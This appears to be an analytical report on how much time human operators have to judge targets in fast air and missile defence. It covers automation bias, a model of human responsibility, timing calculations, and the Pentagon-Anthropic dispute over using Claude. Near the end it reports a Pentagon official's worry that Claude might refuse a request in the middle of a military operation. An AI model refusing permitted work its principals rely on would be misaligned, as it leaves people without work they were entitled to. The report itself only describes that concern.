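In the top row, most of the machine's "target" labels are correct, so the operator should fire at a labelled contact unless their own evidence against it is about 3 to 1 or stronger. To an observer, such an operator would seem to be simply pressing "approve".

In the bottom row, the machine is just as accurate, but 84 percent of its "target" labels are wrong because real targets are so rare. The operator now needs independent evidence that clearly favours firing. Someone who learned to trust the machine in wartime could make terrible mistakes with it in peacetime traffic.

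*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. The table suggests that it is hard to spot because agreeing with a good machine is often right. The operator needs to know how often the machine is wrong in the present situation, which a simple label does not show.

Aids for telling friend from foe raise a similar difficulty. ARI bases its five-second proposal partly on a 2011 Canadian defence report by Bryant and Smith, which compares two such aids. An identify-friend-foe system sends a coded question to a contact and waits for the right reply. Blue-force tracking shows the reported positions of friendly units on a map. A correct reply is good evidence that a contact is friendly, but a contact that doesn't reply might be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. An operator in a hurry can easily treat any contact that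 doesn't reply as hostile.

Training only partly reduces these errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. People can also look directly at contradictory information without taking it in, so displaying more data may not help.

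### Advice under time pressure

Psychologists have found that people cope with a tight deadline by working faster, concentrating on the information they consider most important, and ignoring some information altogether. They may also fall back on a familiar method even when it is not the best one. People who have a machine to help them can also let it do the work.

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, tested whether people take a machine's advice when time is short. Participants planned a strike by matching Tomahawk missiles with missions. Each missile needed the right navigation equipment and warhead for its mission. A good plan also covered the most important missions, used missiles with a high chance of hitting, and, where possible, launched them from ships due back in port soon. Participants could match the missiles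 by hand or press a button for an automatic plan, which always met the navigation and warhead requirements but was usually not the best plan available.

Each participant completed two five-minute scenarios. In the harder one, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' order of priority, leaving participants 90 seconds to make a new plan. The researchers analysed data from 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

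The odds of making more use of the automation were twice as high in the harder scenario, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.16 to 3.42. If half the participants had used it at least once in the easy scenario, doubling the odds would raise that share to two thirds in the harder one. The quality of the final plans did not differ significantly between the scenarios.

Boussemart and colleagues point out that this result could mean either that the automation made up for the lost time or that the deadline wasn't tight enough to do any harm. With only 16 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate drop in quality. The new orders gave participants a second plan to make, so they may have used the button more because of the extra work rather than the deadline.

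Some participants refused to use the machine because they disliked relying on an unfamiliar algorithm that the researchers had described as imperfect. Several others said afterwards that they should have used it but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The participant with the best result in the harder scenario accepted the automatic plan as good enough and then changed one pair of assignments.

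That participant benefited from the machine's speed and still improved on its work, but only had to improve a plan that was already valid. The automation never proposed an impossible match, so the experiment did not test whether people under pressure would notice a serious mistake. It also did not measure how long people take to judge a single target. It shows that some people rely on a machine more when time is short, which is necessary for automation bias but not the same thing.

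M. L. Cummings, a co-author of that experiment, had already written about the danger in a 2004 paper on time-critical decision support. ARI cites the paper for the claim that automation bias gets worse as the time to decide shrinks. Cummings advised against high levels of automation in such settings because the settings are risky and complex and the machine's advice cannot be perfectly reliable. Advice that is usually good can be especially dangerous when it is wrong, because the operator has got used to accepting it.

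Whether advice saves time depends largely on what the operator does with it. Suppose a person needs eight seconds to assess a contact independently and one second to accept a machine's label. With 20 seconds available, they can assess the contact and compare their judgement with the label, and a disagreement may prevent a mistake. With five seconds, they have time only to accept the label, which saves seven seconds by replacing their judgement with the machine's.

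A better option is for the machine to do only part of the person's work. It might pick out the one contact that needs attention, show its course over the last minute and display the reason for its label. The operator could then check the doubtful point instead of reassessing the whole situation. This should save time, and it could also improve accuracy if the operator can see evidence that the machine has not used or has misinterpreted.

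### How much of the outcome comes from the person

The ResQu model is meant to measure directly how much a person contributes to a decision, which can't be learned from how often they approve a machine's recommendations. It measures how much uncertainty about the final action remains once the machine's label is known. The person has no separate influence if the label is enough to predict every shot, and decides everything if the label is useless for predicting shots.

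The model measures uncertainty with *entropy*, written *H* and counted in bits. An action that is certain has an entropy of zero, and one that is as unpredictable as a coin toss has an entropy of one bit. For a weapon where the person has the final say, Douer and Meyer define the human share of responsibility as:

Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X)

*X* is the person's action, to fire or hold fire, and *Y* is the machine's label. *H(X)* is the overall uncertainty about the action, and *H(X | Y)* is the uncertainty that remains when the label is known.

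Consider two operators who each see 100 contacts. The machine labels 20 of them as targets, and each operator fires at 20.

| Machine's label | Operator A fires | Operator A holds fire | Operator B fires | Operator B holds fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Target" (20 contacts) | 19 | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| "Not a target" (80 contacts) | 1 | 79 | 8 | 72 |

Both operators fire 20 percent of the time, so for both of them:

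H(X) = −(0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8) = 0.72 bits

Operator A nearly always follows the machine. Among the contacts labelled "target", A fires 95 percent of the time, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty. Among the rest, A fires 1.25 percent of the time, which leaves 0.10 bits. Weighting these by the number of contacts gives:

H(X | Y) = 0.2 × 0.29 + 0.8 × 0.10 ≈ 0.13 bits

A's share is 0.13 / 0.72, or about 18 percent, and Operator B's is 0.57 / 0.72, or about 79 percent. Both operators have the same job title and the same button, but B has about four times as much influence on which contacts the weapon fires at.

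Douer and Meyer then calculate the share an ideally rational operator would have. They assume that this operator knows how good the machine is, has different evidence from the machine's and agrees with its designers about how bad each kind of error is. Under those assumptions, the share depends mainly on how the machine's sensitivity compares with the person's. The person's share falls below 20 percent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the person's share is 40 to 60 percent if both are accurate and 60 to 80 percent if both are poor.

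The person keeps more influence if they value the outcomes differently from the machine's designers. If their threshold for firing is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's, their share of the influence rises to between 40 and 50 percent, even when the machine is three times as sensitive as they are. An operator who cares much more than the designers about sparing civilians would therefore overrule the machine quite often.

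Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They argue that as machines improve, people may be kept in the loop only to satisfy a rule, and then be blamed for outcomes they barely influenced. They call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Their warning about blame is convincing, but a person with a low share may still be useful. Suppose an operator sees 1,000 contacts, of which the machine labels 200 as targets. The operator agrees with every label except one, on an airliner. The formula gives this operator a share of about 1 percent, although refusing to fire at the airliner may have saved hundreds of lives.

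Conversely, an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin for every contact would have a share of 100 percent, because the model measures how much influence the operator had, not whether that influence was good. Anyone who uses the model to assess a weapon should also look at the errors, especially the cases where the person and the machine disagreed.

The model also leaves out time, so it gives the same result for a human in the loop, who must approve an attack, and a human on the loop, who can veto it. The two are equivalent only if the person always decides before the deadline. If the decision comes too late, the weapon holds fire in the first case and fires in the second, whatever the person decides.

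Haste can reduce the operator's influence even when they answer in time. If an operator with plenty of time is as accurate as the machine, the operator's share of the decision is around half. If hurrying halves the operator's sensitivity, that share drops to about 20 percent. This calculation extends the model beyond what Douer and Meyer tested, but it fits their mathematics. A designer could give the operator full authority over every shot but so little time that the machine still makes most of the decision.

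### Measured times and error rates

Only the two button-pressing times in this table come from military samples. The others come from civilians, apart from one experienced US Air Force officer among the strike planners. Boussemart and colleagues caution that trained Navy planners might behave differently from the students in their study.

| Task | Time | Errors | Military participants? |
|---|---|---|---|
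| Press a button at an expected signal | 0.26 seconds on average | Not given for this sample; 3.2% false alarms in the New Zealand test | Yes |
| Make a simple choice between responses | 0.59 seconds on average | Not given for this sample; 6.5% wrong buttons in the New Zealand test | Yes |
| Spot a cancer in an X-ray | 0.25 seconds of viewing | 30% of obvious and 70% of subtle cancers missed | No, radiologists |
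| Take over from an automated car | 2.72 seconds on average; 2.25 in urgent situations | Not measured | No |
| Count the cars in a traffic scene | Little improvement after 7 seconds | No percentage given | No |
| Anticipate a hidden road hazard after automated driving | At least 8 seconds | Same accuracy as drivers in control throughout | No |
| Locate the cars in a traffic scene | Little improvement after 12 seconds | No percentage given | No |
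| Judge the cars' relative speeds | Still improving at 20 seconds | No percentage given | No |
| Revise a missile strike plan with a machine's help | 90 seconds allowed | No significant change in plan quality | One Air Force officer; most were students |

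## How much time do fast engagements leave for a person?

An operator who needs seven seconds to judge a contact has enough time to stop some weapons but not nearly enough to stop others. The time available depends mainly on the threat's speed and how far away the defence first detects it.

### Calculating the time available

A ship has to hit an incoming missile some distance away, because the fragments of a missile destroyed at the last moment can still strike the ship. The total time is therefore the time the missile takes to travel from the point of detection to the point of interception. Tracking, for which the radar needs several looks at the missile, and the interceptor's own flight both come off that total:

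time available = (detection range − interception range) / threat speed − tracking time − interceptor flight time

Against a missile flying just above the sea, the curve of the Earth often limits the detection range. The horizon seen from a height *h* is about √(2*Rh*) away, where *R* is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so engineers usually do the calculation as if the Earth were a third larger than it is. With the distance *d* in kilometres and the heights of the radar and the missile, *h₁* and *h₂*, in metres, this gives:

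d = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

Suppose a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and the missile flies at 5 metres. The radar can first detect the missile at a range of 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24) = 27.6 kilometres.

Suppose also that the ship must intercept the missile at 5 kilometres and needs 4 seconds to track it. Its interceptor averages 800 metres per second, so it takes 6.3 seconds to get there. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the 22.6 kilometres between detection and interception in about 75 seconds. Subtracting the tracking time and the interceptor's flight time leaves the operator about 65 seconds. A missile travelling at 1,000 metres per second covers the distance in 22.6 seconds, which leaves about 12 seconds.

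The faster missile is just over three times as fast as the slower one, but it leaves a person less than a fifth as much time, because tracking and the interceptor's flight take 10.3 seconds in both cases.

Raising the radar gives the operator far more time to decide than faster reactions would. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could in principle detect the same missile 235 kilometres away. If the aircraft passed the track to the ship, and its radar could pick the missile out against the waves, the operator would have almost 220 seconds to decide about the faster missile instead of 12. Cutting the operator's reaction time from 0.3 to 0.2 seconds would add only a tenth of a second.

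The formula also assumes that each step waits for the one before, but in practice the steps can overlap. An operator can start assessing a contact while the radar is still tracking it. If the ship can destroy its own interceptor in flight, the operator can fire first and keep thinking for a few more seconds. At best, these two measures would extend the 12 seconds to nearly 23.

In a *shoot-look-shoot* defence, the crew fires one interceptor, checks whether it hit and fires another if it missed. To leave time for the second shot, it has to fire the first one earlier. If the check takes 3 seconds, the operator has about 52 seconds against the slower missile instead of 65. Against the faster one, the crew would have to fire the first interceptor when the missile was 32 kilometres away and still below the horizon. It could fire two interceptors together, but it would not have time to check whether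 the first had hit before firing the second.

### From rocket-propelled grenades to hypersonic missiles

A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away at 300 metres per second arrives in about 0.33 seconds. A person might just manage to press a button in that time, but the defence also has to detect the grenade and hit it before it arrives, so nobody would have time to approve the defensive shot.

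The table compares this case with several others. The inputs are illustrative round numbers, not the specifications of particular weapons. The "react" category starts at about 0.3 seconds and the "judge" category at 5 seconds.

| Threat | Assumptions | Time available | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket-propelled grenade | Fired from 100 m at 300 m/s | Less than 0.33 seconds | Too little time to react |
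| Small drone emerging from behind trees | Seen at 300 m, flying at 100 km/h; stopped at 50 m; 4 s to track, 1 s to hit | 4 seconds | React but not judge |
| Mortar round | Fired from 3 km, 25 s in flight; detected after 3 s and intercepted 5 s before impact; 4 s to track, 2 s of interceptor flight | 11 seconds | Judge, with little to spare |
| Fast sea-skimming missile | 1,000 m/s, as above | 12 seconds | Judge, with little to spare |
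| Slower sea-skimming missile | 300 m/s, as above | 65 seconds | Judge |
| Small drone over open ground | Seen at 3 km, flying at 100 km/h; stopped at 500 m; 4 s to track, 1 s to hit | 85 seconds | Judge |
| Hypersonic missile at high altitude | 1,700 m/s; detected at 300 km and intercepted at 50 km; 10 s to track, 40 s of interceptor flight | 97 seconds | Judge |

The five-second boundary is rough. Judging by the driving experiments, even 12 seconds may be too little for someone who has just looked up, but a crew already following the contact may need less than five.

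Mortar rounds are easier to judge in 11 seconds than it might seem, because no airliner follows the path of a mortar round. The operator mainly has to check that the interceptor's path is clear. A fast radar contact near a civilian air route could need much more thought in the same time.

The small drone appears twice because the terrain matters more than the drone's speed. A person has 85 seconds if the defence sees the drone across open ground, but only 4 seconds if it emerges from behind trees.

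The hypersonic missile is more than five times as fast as the slower sea-skimmer, yet it leaves more time because it flies high enough for a radar to detect it from hundreds of kilometres away. But if the radar first detects it at 150 kilometres instead of 300, the time available falls from 97 seconds to 9.

JAPCC expects decision cycles to shrink towards zero when forces launch hypersonic weapons or defend against them. It recommends that operators actively consent to an automated system's actions except when almost no time remains. This rule is sensible, but JAPCC gives no timings, and a missile's speed alone does not show which situations qualify as exceptions. The clearest exceptions in the table are a grenade and a small drone, which both travel far below hypersonic speed.

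### Many threats at once

In a *saturation attack*, more threats arrive at once than the defence can handle one at a time. An operator who has 15 seconds and needs 5 for each judgement can approve three targets individually. If a fourth missile arrives with the others, either it will get through or the weapon will have to fire at it without individual approval.

The number of targets an operator can judge is the time available divided by the time per judgement, rounded down. At five seconds per judgement, the same operator could judge 13 targets in 65 seconds but only two in 12 seconds. Reaction time hardly affects the result. Eliminating the 0.3-second reaction time would shorten each judgement to 4.7 seconds, and the operator would still finish only three in 15 seconds.

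Threats that arrive one after another are easier to manage. An operator who needs 5 seconds per target can keep up indefinitely if a new one appears every 5 seconds. If one appears every 4 seconds, the operator falls another second behind with each target. If each target must be judged within 15 seconds of appearing, the operator will judge the first 11 in time and finish the 12th a second late.

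Adding operators helps if they divide the targets clearly. Four people could judge 12 simultaneous targets in 15 seconds, but two of them might judge the same missile while nobody looked at another. A commander could also approve a group of similar contacts with one decision, which saves a lot of time but makes it easier to miss one that does not belong.

The weapons can become saturated too. In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described hundreds of drones descending on a military base at night while the troops are asleep, and an AI-guided laser shooting them down because a human could not. Suppose 200 drones approach over open ground, leaving about 85 seconds to stop them. One person taking 5 seconds per drone could approve 17 shots. A fully automatic laser that needed 3 seconds to burn through each drone would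 destroy about 28, so more than 170 would still reach the base.

The base would need eight such lasers to stop all 200, and a person approving one shot at a time would then be the main obstacle. Michael's drone example, like General Murray's swarm, is a good argument for automation because of the operator's workload.

### Operators at a distance

A remote operator also loses time to the communication link, because the sensor's picture has to reach the operator and the command has to travel back to the weapon.

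A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, so a signal travelling at the speed of light takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up to it and down again. Sending a picture and receiving a reply therefore takes at least 0.48 seconds, which is longer than a simple reaction. Compressing the video and passing it through ground stations add to the delay. Satellites in low orbit have much shorter delays because they are closer.

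Suppose the total delay is 1.5 seconds. An operator with 65 seconds would hardly notice. An operator with 15 seconds would have 13.5 left, enough for two five-second judgements instead of three. An operator with only 4 seconds would lose more than a third of that time.

The same delay makes it harder for a person to stop a weapon that fires by itself. If the weapon displays its intended target one second before firing, and the picture and the stop command together take 1.5 seconds to travel, the command will arrive too late however quickly the person presses the button. A human on the loop can intervene only if the signal delay is short enough to leave time to react.

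Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator altogether. In a podcast interview, All-In's *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), Michael said that Russian and Ukrainian drones that lose contact with their operators start searching a defined box for their target, and that both sides are beginning to use AI for this. Once the link is gone, a faster operator makes no difference, because the drone has to continue under earlier instructions, return or abort the mission.

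### Ninety seconds against a hypersonic missile

In the same podcast, published on 6 March 2026, Michael argued that the Pentagon needed AI for Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile-defence shield. He imagined the United States trying to hit a rising Chinese hypersonic missile from space, with "90 seconds before it separates" and releases decoys that hide the real payload. Michael said a human "doesn't have the reaction time" and might not be able to pick out the target by eye.

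Ninety seconds is 300 times a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. A person given only a tenth of that period would have 9 seconds, or 30 reaction times, so the difficulty must come from the other things that have to happen in those 90 seconds.

Michael repeated the scenario to a Senate subcommittee on 19 May. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, he said a space-based interceptor could hopefully hit a Chinese hypersonic missile "in the first 90 seconds of launch", before it separated into decoys and multiple munitions. As in the podcast, the time available runs from the missile's launch to its separation, which is long before it reaches the United States.

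Other versions leave out the separation. Pirate Wires quotes Michael describing a missile barrage "coming at us at hypersonic speeds", with 90 seconds to act. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* summarises the podcast scenario as one in which there are only 90 seconds to respond to a missile. A reader could easily take either version to mean that the missile will hit in 90 seconds.

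A missile travelling at 1,700 metres per second is 153 kilometres from its target 90 seconds before impact. With the interception range, tracking time and interceptor flight time in the table above, the defence would have about 11 seconds to decide. In that time, one operator could approve only two shots individually, so a barrage would overwhelm them.

In the version Michael gave the senators, the defence would try to hit a missile while its engines are still burning, which is called a *boost-phase intercept*. The US National Academies estimate that this phase lasts 60 to 300 seconds, depending on the missile's range and propellant. Michael's 90 seconds is therefore plausible for a missile that burns its fuel quickly.

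The American Physical Society (APS, 2025) estimates that an interceptor has to reach an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) within about two to four minutes of the missile's launch. Remote sensors must first detect the launch. The defence must then estimate the missile's path, calculate where to aim, and fire less than a minute after the sensors confirm the launch. An earlier study by the society, *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems*, likewise attributes the difficulty of interception chiefly to the short time for detection, decision, launch and interception.

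The longer a person takes to decide, the less time the interceptor has to fly. Suppose the defence needs 30 of the 90 seconds to confirm the launch and calculate an aim point, and an interceptor in orbit averages 4 kilometres per second. If the defence fires automatically, the interceptor has 60 seconds to fly and can reach a missile 240 kilometres away. If a person first takes 10 seconds to decide, the interceptor can reach only 200 kilometres.

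Interceptors in orbit keep moving around the Earth, so the defence needs enough of them to have one within reach at any moment. The area each can cover is roughly proportional to the square of its reach. The table shows how many interceptors this simplified defence would need as the person takes longer.

| Time the person takes | Time left for the interceptor's flight | Reach | Interceptors needed, compared with automatic firing |
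|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 seconds | 240 km | 1 |
| 0.3 seconds | 59.7 seconds | 239 km | 1.01 times as many |
| 10 seconds | 50 seconds | 200 km | 1.44 times as many |
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 120 km | 4 times as many |

Allowing time for a simple reaction would increase the size of the system by about 1 percent, whereas allowing ten seconds for judgement would increase it by 44 percent. Human approval is therefore possible in this scenario, but the larger system could be very expensive. Michael's argument would be stronger if he focused on the cost of allowing time for judgement instead of on reaction time.

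APS estimates that a defence would need at least 400 interceptors in orbit to stop one Hwasong-15, a liquid-fuelled North Korean ICBM, and about 4,000 to stop ten launched together. For the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns for a much shorter time, the numbers rise to at least 1,600 and about 16,000. These estimates already assume almost automatic firing, so replacing a person with a computer would not reduce them.

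The National Academies also rate space-based interceptors as poor against a salvo, meaning several missiles fired together. They list decision time, basing and geography as weaknesses of boost-phase interceptors on land or at sea, so the time a person takes is one of several limits.

In Michael's scenario, the missile has not yet released decoys during the first 90 seconds, so the defence has to tell them from warheads only if the interceptors miss. A warhead on an intercontinental path then coasts through space for many minutes, which gives the defence much more time but a harder target to identify. APS concludes that the main US system for intercepting warheads at that stage cannot reliably distinguish them from decoys, and that the government has made little progress on the problem. AI might help there, as Michael suggests, but the advantage would come from interpreting sensor data better,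 not from reacting faster than a person.

In the first 90 seconds, a person could also judge whether the rocket is part of an attack. Like an attacking missile, a test missile or a rocket carrying a satellite first appears as a bright plume rising from the ground. Knowing that a country has announced a launch, or that two governments are in a crisis, could change how officials interpret that plume. They could review much of this information and set the conditions for firing before the launch.

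Michael called the interception "pretty low risk" because it happens in space and the target is a missile trying to hit the United States. This assumes that the defence has identified the missile correctly. APS is more worried about errors. It says that interceptors fired at a North Korean ICBM might have to fly over China, and that parts of them would come down in China or Russia. It warns that firing such a system by mistake could have very serious consequences. A mistaken shot at a Chinese rocket could be even worse, because China might take it as the start of a war.

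The United States also currently lacks the interceptor in the scenario, and the operator's speed will not become a practical limit until it has one. Legis1 reports that a Pentagon official told a Senate hearing on 27 April 2026 that the country had "no defense against hypersonic weapons or cruise missiles today". He was presumably talking about protecting the whole country, since some ships and ground batteries can shoot down cruise missiles.

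### The 90 seconds in the dispute with Anthropic

Michael used the scenario in an argument with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and found terms in Anthropic's contract that he considered unworkable for a military customer, including a ban on using Claude to plan strikes. He wanted permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic says it sought only two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

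An earlier version of the scenario involved an ICBM rather than a hypersonic missile. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* reports that at a January 2026 meeting, Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot one down. A defence official said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in effect that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

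If Amodei did give that answer, Michael's objection was sound, because ninety seconds is far too short to telephone a supplier and negotiate an exception to a contract. The parties therefore need to settle the rules beforehand, but a trained officer at a console might still have time to approve a shot.

By Michael's own account, the company was willing to make an exception for the missile. He told the podcast that it also offered one for the drone swarm, but that he could not predict every use the military would need over the next 20 years. So the two sides seem to have agreed that computers could play a part in a very fast defence. They disagreed about whether Anthropic could set limits on other uses and who would decide new cases.

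Anthropic's stated objection to fully autonomous weapons was also about reliability. It argued that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. A short deadline does not resolve this objection and may strengthen it, because people have less time to notice a mistake. Michael replied that the acceptable risk depends on the setting. He was comfortable with a laser that might miss a drone, but said he would take less risk in a densely populated area.

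None of these accounts explains what Claude would do during the interception. Claude is a general-purpose language model, whereas missile defences normally use specialised software to track targets and guide interceptors. Claude might help engineers design such a system or officers plan its use, and neither task has a 90-second deadline.

Michael finally turned against Anthropic over its question about a military raid, not over the missile scenario. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* that he became alarmed when Anthropic asked the software firm Palantir whether the military had used Claude in its January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael feared that, in the middle of an operation, the company might withdraw the software or the model might refuse a request. Anthropic described the inquiry as routine.

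In early March 2026, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using its products in their defence work. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

Michael defended the decision at the May hearing and said that the terms still in force prohibited using Claude to "direct interceptions like of a drone" (official transcript, Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that it had agreed to missile-defence uses. Both could be true if the company offered exceptions during the talks but the two sides never wrote them into the contract.

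Senator Mark Kelly asked why, if the product was so dangerous, troops were still using it in the war with Iran. Michael answered that the Pentagon had stopped all updates and frozen the code so nobody could change it during a battle. According to The Cipher Brief, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later overruled the designation for Anthropic's contract with the National Security Agency. The revised contract dropped the demand for "any lawful use" and restricted the use of Anthropic's tools for processing data on American citizens.

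## How do armed forces set up defensive weapons that must fire within seconds?

Armed forces usually rely on pre-authorisation when an attack will leave too little time to judge each target. Commanders make most of the judgements beforehand, and the crew then switches the weapon on and watches it. Navies and air-defence units have done this for decades.

Anti-ship missiles did much to create the need for defensive weapons that fire within seconds. Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying missiles in 1967, and Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, trace the American Phalanx gun to the worries that followed. The US Navy developed Aegis, which connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles, for a similar reason. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan explained in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that the Navy needed to stop many cruise missiles attacking a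 group of ships at nearly the same time. Failures in live firings, especially in the 1960s, had helped show that its older weapons could not do this.

### Writing the rules in advance

On US warships, "doctrine" can mean instructions that the crew enters into the combat system before an attack. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Department of Defense specification for ships' technical manuals, describes crews entering doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats.

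Such an instruction can work like an if-then rule. In an invented example, a ship's officers might allow automatic fire for the next 30 minutes at any contact that meets all of these conditions:

- it is within 30 kilometres of the ship, to the north-east
- it is flying below 100 metres
- it is travelling faster than 200 metres per second
- it is heading almost straight for the ship
- it does not answer the friend-or-foe signal

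Speed alone would be a poor test, because an airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second, nearly as fast as some anti-ship missiles. The altitude condition rules out the airliner, which cruises at around 10,000 metres. But a friendly fighter returning low and fast with a broken transponder would meet every condition. The officers have to foresee that case when they write the rule, or keep friendly aircraft out of the area.

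Land units set similar limits. Under the U.S. Army's 2020 air-defence manual, each unit has a *sector of fire* with left and right limits, and engagement priorities to follow inside it. Planners also work out how far from the defended site a weapon must stop each kind of threat, and therefore how early it must fire.

### One engagement, from activation to ceasefire

Suppose a Patriot battery is defending an air base against ballistic missiles, and its crew has chosen the automatic mode. The Army's manual divides an engagement into six steps, from surveillance to assessment. The table lists them in order, along with the decisions that come before and after.

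| Step | What happens | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rules | Headquarters issues the rules of engagement and says what to defend | Which targets the battery may fire at, where and when |
| Activate | The crew points the radar along its sector and selects the modes | Whether to let the battery fire automatically |
| Surveil | The radar searches the sky | None |
| Detect | The radar picks up an object | None |
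| Track and identify | The computer follows the object and classifies it as a ballistic missile | None, unless the crew has chosen to identify contacts itself |
| Evaluate the threat and assign a weapon | The computer predicts where and when the missile will land and picks a launcher | None, though the operator can see the result |
| Engage | The battery fires | Whether to override the launch |
| Assess | The radar shows whether the interceptor hit | Whether to fire again, if the crew has not settled this in advance |
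| Cease fire | The crew stops further launches | Whether the attack is over and the battery should leave automatic mode |

Armed forces can spend hours deciding what rules to set and whether to activate the battery, but any override must come within seconds, while the missile is on its way.

The crew or its headquarters can also decide in advance how many interceptors to fire. The Army lists three methods of fire besides shoot-look-shoot. In a *salvo*, two missiles leave different launchers at almost the same time. In a *ripple*, two or more follow at set intervals. In *shoot-new target-shoot*, the crew fires once and moves straight to another target without checking the result.

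Whether to fire interceptors singly or in salvos depends partly on how many attacking missiles the commander is prepared to let through. The Army's example of a design goal is to let through less than 10 percent. If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting, one shot lets through 30 percent of the missiles and two let through 9 percent, assuming that the shots succeed or fail independently. Meeting the goal with salvos would therefore use two interceptors on every missile and halve the number of missiles the battery could engage. Officers need to do this calculation before a raid because they won't have time during it.

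The last decision in the table is easy to neglect. If the crew leaves the battery in automatic mode after the raid, it is still authorized to fire just as friendly aircraft start returning to base.

### What happens if the operator does nothing

Patriot has separate settings for identifying targets and for engaging them. An early U.S. Army manual lists automatic and manual modes for identification, and automatic and semiautomatic modes for engagement. *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), a later Army guide for the officers who run Patriot units, describes how the software works out which tracks are hostile and threatening, ranks them and shows the operators the result. Depending on the mode, the software then either carries out the engagements or waits for the operator to order them. The operator can override any automatic decision to engage.

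The setting for identification can matter as much as the one for firing. If a crew identified contacts by hand but left firing on automatic, labelling a contact "hostile" would in effect be the decision to shoot. If the computer identified contacts and a person ordered every shot, that person might be relying entirely on the computer's label.

Aegis normally involves an operator too. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an article from the Navy laboratory that helps develop the system, describes a sequence that takes seconds. The radar detects a threat, computers merge data from several sensors into one track, operators select a weapon, and the computer calculates when and where to fire. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that human supervisors can override the automatic pairing of weapons with targets.

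Crews can also let the system carry out more of the sequence automatically. The Navy's specification, which covers ship combat systems in general, refers to automatic and semiautomatic modes. *AEGIS Combat System (AI)*, a page on the anonymous website Artificial Weapons, calls the fully automatic mode of Aegis "Auto Special" and claims that it engages all detected threats without human approval when there is no time to get it. This is weak evidence, and "all detected threats" is probably too broad if the crew's doctrine limits what the system may fire at.

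Phalanx is the last line of defence on many warships. It combines a radar and a rapid-fire gun on one mount. In automatic mode it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires by itself, while in manual mode it fires only when an operator commands it.

| Weapon and mode | What the operator must do | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semiautomatic | Order each engagement | It holds fire |
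| Patriot, automatic | Watch, and override any mistaken engagement | It fires |
| Aegis, operator selecting weapons | Select a weapon for the target | It holds fire |
| Aegis, automatic under stored doctrine | Enter the doctrine beforehand, then watch and override if necessary | It fires at contacts that match the doctrine |
| Phalanx, manual | Give the command to fire | It holds fire |
| Phalanx, automatic | Watch, and stop the gun if necessary | It fires |

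The crew's choice of mode determines which mistake is likely when an operator is slow or distracted. In the automatic modes, the defence still works, but the operator cannot stop it in time if it targets a friendly aircraft. In the other modes, the operator may let a missile through.

Bode and Watts, who catalogued 28 air-defence systems, argue that the difference between requiring an operator's approval and allowing a veto can vanish in practice. When a weapon works at machine speed, they say, the approval requirement becomes a veto with a time limit. That describes how a hurried operator is likely to behave, but the two modes still differ if the operator freezes, because a weapon that requires approval will not fire.

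A ship's crew has only seconds to veto an engagement by the Phalanx gun. If the gun opens fire at two kilometres, a missile travelling at 300 metres per second is less than seven seconds from the ship, and one travelling at 1,000 metres per second is two seconds away. The crew's main decision is when to switch the gun to automatic, which they can do minutes earlier.

### Armoured vehicles

An *active protection system* is a set of sensors and countermeasures, such as small interceptors, mounted on an armoured vehicle. ARI names two, Trophy and Iron Fist, which defeat rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles. They act too quickly for anyone to approve a shot, so the crew can decide only whether the system is on.

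Deciding whether to switch on a vehicle's defensive system takes some thought, because destroying a warhead beside the vehicle can injure people on foot. A commander can keep soldiers at a distance or, in a crowded street, switch the system off and accept the risk from rockets.

Active protection systems are unusually well suited to pre-authorisation because very few objects other than weapons fly straight at a vehicle at 300 metres per second. They also protect only the space around the vehicle, so a false alarm might hurt someone standing nearby but will not bring down an airliner.

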